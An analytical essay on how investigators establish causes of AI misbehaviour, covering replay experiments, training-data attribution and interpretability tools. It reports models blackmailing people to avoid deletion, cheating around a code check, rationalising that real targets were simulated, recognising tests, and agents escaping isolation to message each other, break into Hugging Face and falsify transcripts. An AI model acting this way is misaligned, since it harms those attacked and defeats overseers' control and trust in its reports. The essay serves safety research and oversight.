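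Hopman and colleagues studied a scenario in which models blackmail people who are about to delete them. Removing an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's own goals cut Claude Opus 4.1's rate of blackmail from 86% to 18%. The instruction made a large difference, but something else must explain the blackmail that remained.

Ten examples picked to make a point also can't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent. "Benign" here describes only the motive. A confused model poses much the same problem as a defiant one for whoever has to shut it down, at least until someone finds the right wording. Investigators can also err by judging behaviour benign, as in Anthropic's July account, where the first explanation was benign and the replays contradicted it.

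The essay's own case study is a better guide to the method. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to some code and then save its work. The code already contained so many errors that the check blocked the save. In 13% of runs the model worked around the check, against its instructions, and its reasoning contained remarks about how much work the fixes would be. The investigators turned each possible explanation into a prediction:

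- If it was avoiding work, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix. It did, and the rate fell smoothly.
- If it sincerely thought that the errors should stay, it should sometimes give that advice when asked about the situation in the third person. It never did.
- If it knew that the developer would disapprove and wanted to hide what it had done, it should more often choose a narrow review of its work after cheating. It didn't.

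The essay concludes that the laziness was real but finds no substantial evidence of misalignment. It treats the third result cautiously because the model may have recognised that it was being tested, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up.

### When the replay is unlike the original

Editing a model's reasoning can change its behavior regardless of what the edit says. The research model backed off in every replay when investigators began its reasoning with a sentence asserting that the internet was real, and in none when the sentence asserted that it was simulated. A neutral sentence in the same place raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%. The other two sentences should therefore be compared with the neutral one. If investigators compare an edited transcript only with an unedited one, they may attribute to the edit's content an effect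 that any insertion would have had.

Edits can also make a transcript contradictory. AISI's summary included an instruction to Mythos 5 not to attack, but its list of next steps still included parts of the attack. In one of the three replays where the model went ahead with the attack, it discussed the contradiction in its reasoning. Those three replays are therefore partly evidence about how the model resolves conflicting notes. However, a real operator could create the same conflict by changing the rules halfway through a run, so the case is not wholly artificial.

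A larger problem is that AISI's replay starts after Mythos 5 had already acted against the maintainer and filled the transcript with its plans. The model may continue because the transcript shows it already acting this way. A replay from that point can explain why the model didn't stop, but explaining why it began requires an earlier restart.

Inherited decisions also complicate comparisons between models. Anthropic had other models continue the incidents' transcripts to see whether they would have done better. At Mythos 5's point of commitment, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 held back every time. In the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. The first result alone therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 is safer, and in both transcripts Opus 5 was continuing from another model's decisions.

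Researchers can avoid inherited behaviour by rebuilding the whole situation and letting each model start afresh. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. AISI built 100 scenarios and measured how often models got as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 had by far the highest rate in both studies, but the other two models' rates were much higher in Anthropic's, partly because Anthropic also counted lesser steps, such as faking an identity. Each study also used an AI model to play the outside world, and Anthropic's actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Given these differences, the finding that Mythos 5 behaved worst is more believable than any of the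 percentages.

The hardest problem is that a replica is a test, and the model may recognise it as one. A model that recognises a simulation may do things it would never do to real people, and so look worse than it is. A model that recognises a test of its own conduct may behave well for that reason, and so look better than it is. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main replay results. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting the test.

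Two models can also score the same for different reasons. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that doing so would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. If those were their real reasons, a more skilful successor to GPT-5.5 would be likely to attack, and readers could not predict that from GPT-5.5's score of zero.

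### Looking for the cause in training

Replays run the model with its weights already fixed, so they can't explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than neighbouring models. Anthropic searched its training records for an explanation and found no single root cause.

Anthropic's classifiers flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. If training had been rewarding the habit, the rate should have risen. A narrower search found that the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real in about 0.025% of episodes. Most of these were computer tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable, and the websites in those tasks really were mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. This is plausible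 but untested.

A retraining comparison comes closer to an experiment. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it in two ways. One branch included more *alignment tasks*, such as a job that is impossible for a legitimate reason, where only accepting failure earns a reward. The other branch became the released model. Both branches then went through 12 simulated scenarios five times each, and a grader scored their biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

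| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Branch with more alignment tasks | 2.8 |

The strength of this design is that both branches start from the same point, so nothing in the first half of training can explain the difference between them. But the branches may differ in more than the alignment tasks. Anthropic says it trained two versions of Mythos 5, and that the one it released lacked these tasks but also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. If those are the two branches in the table, the penalty is a serious alternative explanation, because a model trained to ask fewer questions may be less likely to stop and check whether a target is real.

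The sample is also smaller than the 60 runs per version suggest. Those runs measure each finished model fairly well, but each version was trained only once, and training twice with identical settings can produce somewhat different models. To connect the experiment more directly to the incident, researchers could place the other branch at step 67 of Mythos 5's transcript and see whether it publishes the package.

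The comparison does support an organisational explanation. Anthropic had left the alignment tasks out because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy, and because staff found the version without them more usable. It now calls that decision a mistake.

Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that it could pass by cheating. In a simplified simulation of an attack by another company's models, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. Training of this kind can therefore sometimes be enough to produce such behaviour. The experiment does not show whether it caused the behaviour of Mythos 5, which was one of the eight models that never carried out the simulated attack.

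*Training-data attribution* aims to trace a behaviour to particular training examples. The ideal experiment would remove one example, retrain the model, and see whether the failure became less likely. Nobody can afford to do this millions of times, so a common method, the influence function, estimates the result from the finished model:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell$$

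Here $\Delta f$ is the estimated change in the probability of the failure after removing one of $n$ training examples. $\nabla \ell$ describes how the model's loss on that example changes with each weight, and $\nabla f$ describes how the probability of the failure changes with each weight. $H$ describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the weights. $\Delta f$ is large in magnitude if the loss on the example and the probability of the failure both depend strongly on weights that the other examples constrain only weakly. If it is large and negative, removing the example should make the failure rarer.

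The estimate is often poor for large models. $H$ has one entry for every pair of weights, or a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights, so engineers have to use rough approximations. The formula also assumes that training had converged and that removing the example would change the weights only slightly.

Even a perfect calculation would have the same weakness as the but-for test. Suppose the clinic's model learned to send false confirmations from ten thousand practice conversations that all rewarded them. Removing any one conversation would change almost nothing, so each would score close to zero, even though together they caused the behavior. Scoring groups of examples helps, but only if someone has guessed the right group.

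Training by reward adds another difficulty, because the formula treats the rest of the data as fixed. In this kind of training, the examples are the model's own attempts, and each one influences later attempts. Engineers can avoid the mathematics by searching the data for particular content, as OpenAI did when it found goblins in its training data. But a search shows where the habit appeared, not which examples taught it. To confirm that a suspect group of examples did, engineers still have to retrain the model without them.

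## What can interpretability tools add?

Replays showed that a notice forbidding access made Opus 4.7 attack the real company much less often, but they did not show how the notice worked inside the network. Similarly, the clinic's engineers know that the blank reply changed the outcome, but not whether the network failed to register it or processed it as a sign of success.

Interpretability methods are meant to fill this gap by showing what a network's activations represent and how they lead to the output. This is useful after a failure if two internal causes could produce the same behaviour now but different behaviour later. For example, a model that ignores blanks and a model that treats them as success would both send the false confirmation, but they might respond differently to "0 bookings made".

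### Reading and intervening

Some tools only read activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier that engineers train to detect one property from the activations, such as whether the text is in French. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for many properties at once, without being given a list of them. It is a separate network that learns a very large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each set of activations by adding a few of them together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in this training requires the features to make sense to people. Someone has to label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most, and the label may describe something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature tracks.

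Other tools change the activations and measure the effect on the output. *Ablation*, which xAI and Anthropic used on lines of instructions, can also remove part of a network's computation, for example by setting some activations to zero. *Steering* strengthens or weakens a feature by adding or subtracting its pattern. *Activation patching* replaces some of the activations in one run with those from another.

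Only tools that intervene on a model's internals test causation directly. A feature might be active before every false confirmation without causing it, because the blank reply both activates the feature and causes the confirmation by another route. Researchers could discover this by changing the feature while leaving the prompt alone, but not by reading the feature more accurately.

### Activation patching in a tiny network

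Patching needs a failing input and a similar input that leads to the right outcome, so the investigator has to choose a contrast before starting. *Behemoth* (2026), a study of how to edit facts in language models, describes essentially this procedure:

1. Run the model on the input that leads to the right outcome, and record the activations.
2. Run it on the failing input, but at one place in the network overwrite the activations with the recorded ones.
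3. Let the rest of the computation continue, and measure how far the output moves towards the right outcome.
4. Repeat for other places.

Researchers measure the effect of a patch in different ways. The tool in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports how much an answer's probability changes, while *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) counts a patch as successful only if the model now ranks the other answer higher.

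Suppose the clinic's model had just three activations, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which all equal 1 after a blank reply and 0 after an error message. Let $s$ be the score for a confirmation minus the score for an apology, and suppose that training has produced the rule

$$s = -3 + 3a + b, \qquad P(\text{confirmation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The third activation, $c$, has no effect on the output.

| Run | $a$, $b$, $c$ | $s$ | Probability of a confirmation |
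|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Error message | 0, 0, 0 | −3 | 5% |
| Blank reply, $a$ patched | 0, 1, 1 | −2 | 12% |
| Blank reply, $b$ patched | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Blank reply, $c$ patched | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 73% |

A probe could detect the blank reply perfectly from any of the three activations, but patching shows that $a$ matters most, $b$ somewhat and $c$ not at all.

The investigator can also patch in the opposite direction to test whether an activation is enough to produce the failure. Copying $a$ from the blank run into the run with the error message gives $s = 0$, so the model would send a false confirmation half the time. This activation alone accounts for much of the failure but not all of it.

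Networks can also contain backups. If the score depended on the larger of $a$ and $c$, patching either one alone would change nothing, so the investigator would have to patch both. The "or" rule for passing the school bus has the same problem. A patch can also put a real network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, much as editing a transcript can make it inconsistent.

### Attribution graphs

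A large model has too many places to patch one by one, but an *attribution graph* estimates many effects at once and shows them as arrows between features. Šekrst and Geld describe how Lindsey and colleagues used one in 2025 to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 names the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

The researchers trained a substitute network to imitate the original using components that people can label. They then ran the question through it and estimated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. In the clinic's tiny network, a graph of these contributions would have an arrow of strength 3 from $a$ to the confirmation, an arrow of strength 1 from $b$, and none from $c$. In the graph for Dallas, a "Texas" feature became active before the answer "Austin".

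The graph was only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by replacing the Texas feature in the original model with a California feature. The model then answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about Texas, the answer would probably have stayed the same or turned into nonsense. The intermediate step might still look different in the original model, because the features come from the substitute model. Šekrst and Geld also note that each graph takes a great deal of human work, which is a bigger problem for explaining thousands of incidents than for explaining a single serious failure.

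Another graph, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), shows a failure very like the clinic's, in which a model disregards a tool's result. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model processed the question, and this precomputed answer influenced its reply more than the tool's result did.

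The graph gives a specific explanation of why the model output 491 rather than 492, but that explanation is still an estimate. A direct test would be to suppress the precomputed answer and check whether the model then outputs 492.

### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first suspected a precomputed answer because of their main invention, the *natural language autoencoder*, which turns activations into English. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One receives the activations at a single token and writes a short description. The other receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error

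$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the original list of activations and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activations and 1 means a perfect copy, the trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The tool's main advantage is that investigators don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt contained any obvious clue, as though the user's "real" language were Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language. The descriptions therefore helped them find a cause that a developer could fix by removing those examples.

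The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than details, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text, since nobody can check claims about the model's internal state in the same way.

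Šekrst and Geld raise the more fundamental objection that the training rewards a description for identifying the activations, even if the description is wrong about what they do. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also reports that rebuilding activations closely may not reproduce the behaviour that went with them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer this by editing descriptions of a model's activations and using the edits to steer the model. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description indicated that the next line would end in "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference. The intended change occurred about half the time. In another test, they changed "even numbers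 are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalised", and the model more often gave the odd number that the user had asked for. Steering with a random pattern had less effect.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these internal states influenced the output, but they do not accept that the states must be beliefs. A state that encodes an instruction, or just a tendency towards even numbers, might respond to steering in the same way.

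### What the readings showed about Mythos 5

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its security tests contains the most developed use of these tools on a real incident. The tests were run with safeguards off and were not part of ordinary service. Anthropic wanted to know whether Mythos 5's activations matched its repeated statements that its environment was simulated.

One tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. The activation may resemble what usually precedes "perhaps" even when the model writes something else. In sentences that called the environment simulated without hedging, the lens's scores for words of uncertainty such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

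Anthropic also used a natural language autoencoder. For 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text raised that possibility.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and says they only weakly suggest that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, because the gap between 11.6% and 8.2% is about three extra positions in every hundred, and positions in the same sentence are not independent measurements. The uncertainty could also have been about something else, such as whether the next step would work.

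The autoencoder may have invented some of the 44 readings. Anthropic doesn't report how often it produces "this is real" when a model is actually in a simulation. If that also happened for 19% of actions, the 44 readings would be no evidence. The word "real" is ambiguous too. According to one description, a real payment page had loaded, which could just mean that the page worked, whether or not it was simulated.

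The autoencoder also found signs of rationalisation in Mythos 5's answers to investigators. Of the 2,430 answers that called the model's actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) had phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" in at least three of the autoencoder's five descriptions. Anthropic suggests that these phrases may only summarise the text, since the model was arguing that it was in a simulation and would probably have carried on.

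The same search on the unreleased research model included a useful comparison. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated that it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real, but in 210 of those it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 had a stable sign of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. If these were the other 15 answers, though, finding none isn't surprising. Even at the same underlying rate, the probability of finding none would be

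$$\left(1 - \frac{10}{210}\right)^{15} \approx 0.48$$

Both of Anthropic's tools only read activations, so even if they had clearly shown that Mythos 5 represented the internet as real, they could not have shown whether this affected its decision to publish the package. Patching could help test this. In the replays where a line of text stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its planned route. Investigators could copy activations from those replays into replays of the original transcript, one layer at a time, and see which layers' activations stopped the upload. Without such a test, the readings add little to the case that Mythos 5 was reckless.

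### Can readings identify a cause?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether reading tools help to explain unexpected behaviour that occurs naturally. They ran models on prompts taken mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and had an AI investigator edit the prompts to find what caused odd responses. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused most of the errors.

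Karvonen and colleagues then had another AI model predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The model was given the transcript, and in some trials it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions included a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases.

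Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching and steering because a predictor that could intervene on the model would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Their finding therefore gives no reason to doubt tools that intervene.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a narrower version of the hint test. A black square marked the correct answer to 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong answer to the 31st. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the autoencoder's description whether the square was responsible. They improved the autoencoder in several ways, including a final stage of training that substantially reduced its false claims. These changes improved results on most of their other tests, but not on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what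 a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, even a perfect reading of the activations would leave out the counterfactual that an explanation needs.

Reading tools do better on models that researchers have trained to have a hidden quirk. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the quirk shows up as something that isn't in the prompt. In an ordinary failure, the cause is often visible in the prompt, like the clinic's blank reply, and the difficulty is knowing that it mattered.

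Defenders of these tools say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses that other methods can test, as with the foreign-language replies. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older models descriptions of four behaviours that the natural language autoencoder had helped to explain, including those replies. The models named the published cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An investigation by editing prompts cost about $1 to $2, so testing many guesses this way may be easier than reading activations. A better defence is that editing the prompt can't settle some questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test but didn't write that it had. Karvonen and colleagues agree that the tools are most needed for such questions, but regard failure on questions with known answers as a bad sign for how the tools will do on these.

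### Features that control a misbehaviour

Among laboratory studies, those on *emergent misalignment* come closest to a full causal explanation. Developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a small set of examples, and bad examples in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

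Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change responsible for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, some with good advice or code and some with bad. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare each version with the original on 44 unrelated prompts. From these features, they picked the 1,000 whose activation had risen most in the misaligned versions.

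So far, they had only a correlation. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of its responses coherent. Subtracting these features made the misaligned versions behave better. The strongest of the ten was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave and weakening it made a misaligned model behave, which is much better evidence than either result alone.

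"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give such advice. These characters also do other bad things. This explains why narrow training had broad effects, which a list of the bad examples would not.

The explanation has gaps. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it produce more factual errors, though steering with a sarcasm feature could. No single feature produced quite the same mixture of misbehaviour as any of the misaligned versions. Wang and colleagues say this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it at will, and had a copy of the model from just before the brief training that caused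 it. Investigators of Mythos 5 had a much longer training process to search.

A feature found by comparing models before and after fine-tuning might be a by-product of misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting the persona patterns before any misaligned model exists. It then intervenes on those patterns in both directions and compares each intervention with a matched random control, because a strong push in any direction might disrupt a model.

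*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the comparison on several models, which gave misaligned responses about 17% to 35% of the time after fine-tuning. In every model, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions became stronger, while those for refusal and empathetic language became weaker. But most of the features that changed a lot had no apparent connection with alignment. An investigator who only read the list of changes, without steering with any of the features, could easily have picked the wrong ones.

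### Failures in ordinary service

The public explanations of GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's antisemitic posts and Waymo's school bus violations don't mention reading, patching or steering activations. Karvonen and colleagues come closer to ordinary use, because most of their prompts came from real conversations, but they sampled new responses instead of investigating a reported failure. Manalu and colleagues used recorded drives, and they intervened on the images and written decisions given to driving models, not on activations.

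No obvious technical barrier prevents the use of activation patching on a driving network after an incident. Suppose a vehicle passed a school bus with flashing lights at sunset. The company could run its network on the recorded images and on copies with the glare removed, then patch activations from the glare-free run into the original run. This might show where in the network the information about the lights was lost. It could also test whether the low confidence came from the glare or from something else the network had learned to associate with that street.

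### More than one mechanism can fit

Researchers use the word *circuit* for a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. A serious objection to any account of this kind is that several incompatible circuits can fit the same behaviour. In the clinic's tiny network, the following rules all give 73% after a blank reply and 5% after an error message:

$$s = -3 + 3a + b, \qquad s = -3 + 4a, \qquad s = -3 + 4c$$

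Someone who only compared inputs with outputs could defend any explanation that fits them. Šekrst and Geld make the same point about the substitute networks behind attribution graphs. If engineers judge a substitute only by its outputs, two different mechanisms that always give the same output will seem equally faithful.

Patching eliminates the wrong rules here because they predict different results when $a$ or $c$ changes alone. Three on-or-off activations have only eight combinations to test, but a thousand have $2^{1000}$, so no set of experiments that researchers could run on a real network will rule out every rival circuit.

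Investigators can accept this if they limit what they claim. The surviving circuits are all consistent with the results of the interventions made so far. A report can therefore state that weakening a feature lowered the failure rate from one figure to another, without claiming to have found the one correct circuit. Engineers need to choose between two surviving circuits only if they would lead to different repairs, in which case the next experiment should distinguish between them.

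Another objection is that these accounts cover only part of the computation. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained each read a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and lost 20% to 40% of the variation even there. As Lewis observed, every explanation leaves out most of the causal history, so incompleteness is a defect only if the missing part contains the cause. Investigators can measure how likely that is. In the tiny network, patching $a$ moves the score from 1 to −2, which is three-quarters of the distance to the right outcome at −3. If a report gives this fraction, readers can also see how much remains unexplained.

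A more practical limit is that patching and steering require the weights, which only the developer has for most leading models. Wang and colleagues worked at OpenAI when they studied GPT-4o, and Anthropic staff read the activations of Mythos 5. An outsider can't repeat either analysis on the same model. Outsiders can still edit prompts and sample responses. Given the results of Karvonen and colleagues, they may not lose much by being unable to read activations, but they can't intervene inside the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained autoencoders for popular open models, which lets others check the method but not Anthropic's findings about Mythos 5.

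### From mechanism to repair

A regulator could reasonably ask what to do on learning that a toxic persona feature became more active. Even engineers can't always work out a repair from a location in a network. In *Behemoth*, patching correctly identified the best place to apply one method of editing facts, but the best place for repairs by fine-tuning was at the other end of the network. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites a similar finding, that a feature's readability does little to predict its usefulness for steering.

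The easiest repair may not require knowing the mechanism. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad code, and fine-tuned it on good code. After 35 small training steps, its rate of misaligned responses was down to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on good health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. A developer could have tried either remedy without knowing about personas, just as the clinic can fix its calendar without knowing what the network computed.

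Knowing the mechanism is more useful for checking whether a repair has worked and whether the problem is returning. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad training examples into good ones, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data. The model still scored zero for misalignment at that level, so a company that tested only behaviour would have missed the change. Misaligned behaviour appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

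Regulators could also take the readings too literally. Anthropic's public announcement of the tool, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes such language at face value will treat a description as testimony, or the lack of an incriminating one as proof of innocence. At the clinic, the description "the calendar has accepted the booking" would be a good reason to try a patch at that point in the network. If the patch didn't change the email, the description would not belong in the explanation, however plausible it sounded.

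## Who should investigate, and with what access?

Most of the good evidence about what causes AI failures has come from the companies whose models failed. Anthropic replayed its incidents and read Mythos 5's activations, and OpenAI searched its training data for references to goblins. A developer has the weights, the transcripts, the training records and the staff who understand them. It also has the most to lose from an honest finding, which could drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic's September retraction shows that a company sometimes publishes a conclusion against its interest, but outsiders can't tell how many such conclusions stay private.

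OpenAI gave outsiders access after an incident in July 2026, which happened during internal tests of hacking ability with safeguards turned off. AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the last serious attack on Hugging Face, and disclosed the incident on July 21.

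### Two reports on the same break-in

OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, the same day METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI begins its account in May, when agents in training first left messages for each other, and includes the warnings it missed. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. If it had kept the tests suspended, the agents that attacked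 Hugging Face would not have been running. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

METR's investigators concentrated on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, and attacked mainly to learn about the automated scorer, because they expected it to reject improperly obtained answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The usual explanation, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave in July, was that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

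This changes the fix, because better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason. The finding relies heavily on chains of thought, which can mislead, but it also fits the agents' actions, since they kept working on the scorer long after they had the answers.

### What the outsiders could not examine

OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question, about a test that other researchers had designed. All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the earlier incidents in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned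 fixes.

Excluding training leaves a large gap in the causal explanation. OpenAI says it trained the model behind most of the break-in while agents already had an unintended message board and internet access. Only OpenAI has been able to check whether training rewarded agents for using them. If it did, the habit may be in the model's weights, and a better-sealed test environment would not remove it.

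The investigators also couldn't run that model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them its own researchers had no access either. This is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it ruled out replay experiments where they were most needed. The model produced 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger of the two sets that OpenAI supplied. Since OpenAI says it encrypted the model rather than deleting it, someone could still run those experiments later.

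OpenAI had planned for two days on site but extended this to six after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data. The investigators eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had found the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, and investigators who see only the runs that went wrong can't work out what was different about the others. The later set was better because it covered agents that had used the message board, whether or not they joined the attack. But only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board, so the transcripts still can't show why most agents never did.

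OpenAI has records of the other agents and could make that comparison. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. Many of the hard tasks were probably impossible, which suggests that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. But agents with hard tasks may also have run for longer and so had more time to find the board.

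The investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the break-in, and METR warns that the agents doing the reading had much worse judgement than human researchers. The agents under investigation had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so investigators need records that the system they are studying cannot alter.

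OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. METR reports that, apart from redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty.

### Was this an independent investigation?

Critics have questioned the outside investigation of OpenAI. A letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the investigation's terms and provided data on only one week. The letter adds that other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also calls the investigation incomplete and limited in scope. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) makes a broader case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check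 On Anthropic?*, arguing that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, that it shares a building with some of those employees, and that a company can withdraw its access at any time.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It says it accepted the terms mainly because early access for outsiders is valuable and because harsh treatment of a company that volunteers information could discourage others from doing the same. METR acknowledges that this concern influenced its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

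That is a reasonable position for a group with no legal powers. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to make this much public, so the alternative was probably no outside report. But investigators who depend on the company to invite them to investigate the next incident have a reason to go easy on it in this one, however honest they are.

The terms seem to have limited METR's questions more than they distorted its answers. METR corrected the popular explanation of the attack and described hundreds of agents joining in, which is unflattering to OpenAI. A sceptic could reply that the findings most damaging to OpenAI's management, such as the decision to let the June test continue, were outside METR's remit. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that decision itself, but no outsider has questioned the people who made it.

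### What METR had asked for

On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the origin of the behaviour, including whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether it appeared suddenly, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

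These questions match several of the six tests. The question about fixes, for example, is a test of prediction. Answering the questions takes far more access than OpenAI gave. The last column of the table lists what Anthropic has announced about a later agreement with METR, which covers the four incidents in Anthropic's own security tests.

| | METR's proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
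| Models | Run all those involved | Could not run the main one | Not announced |
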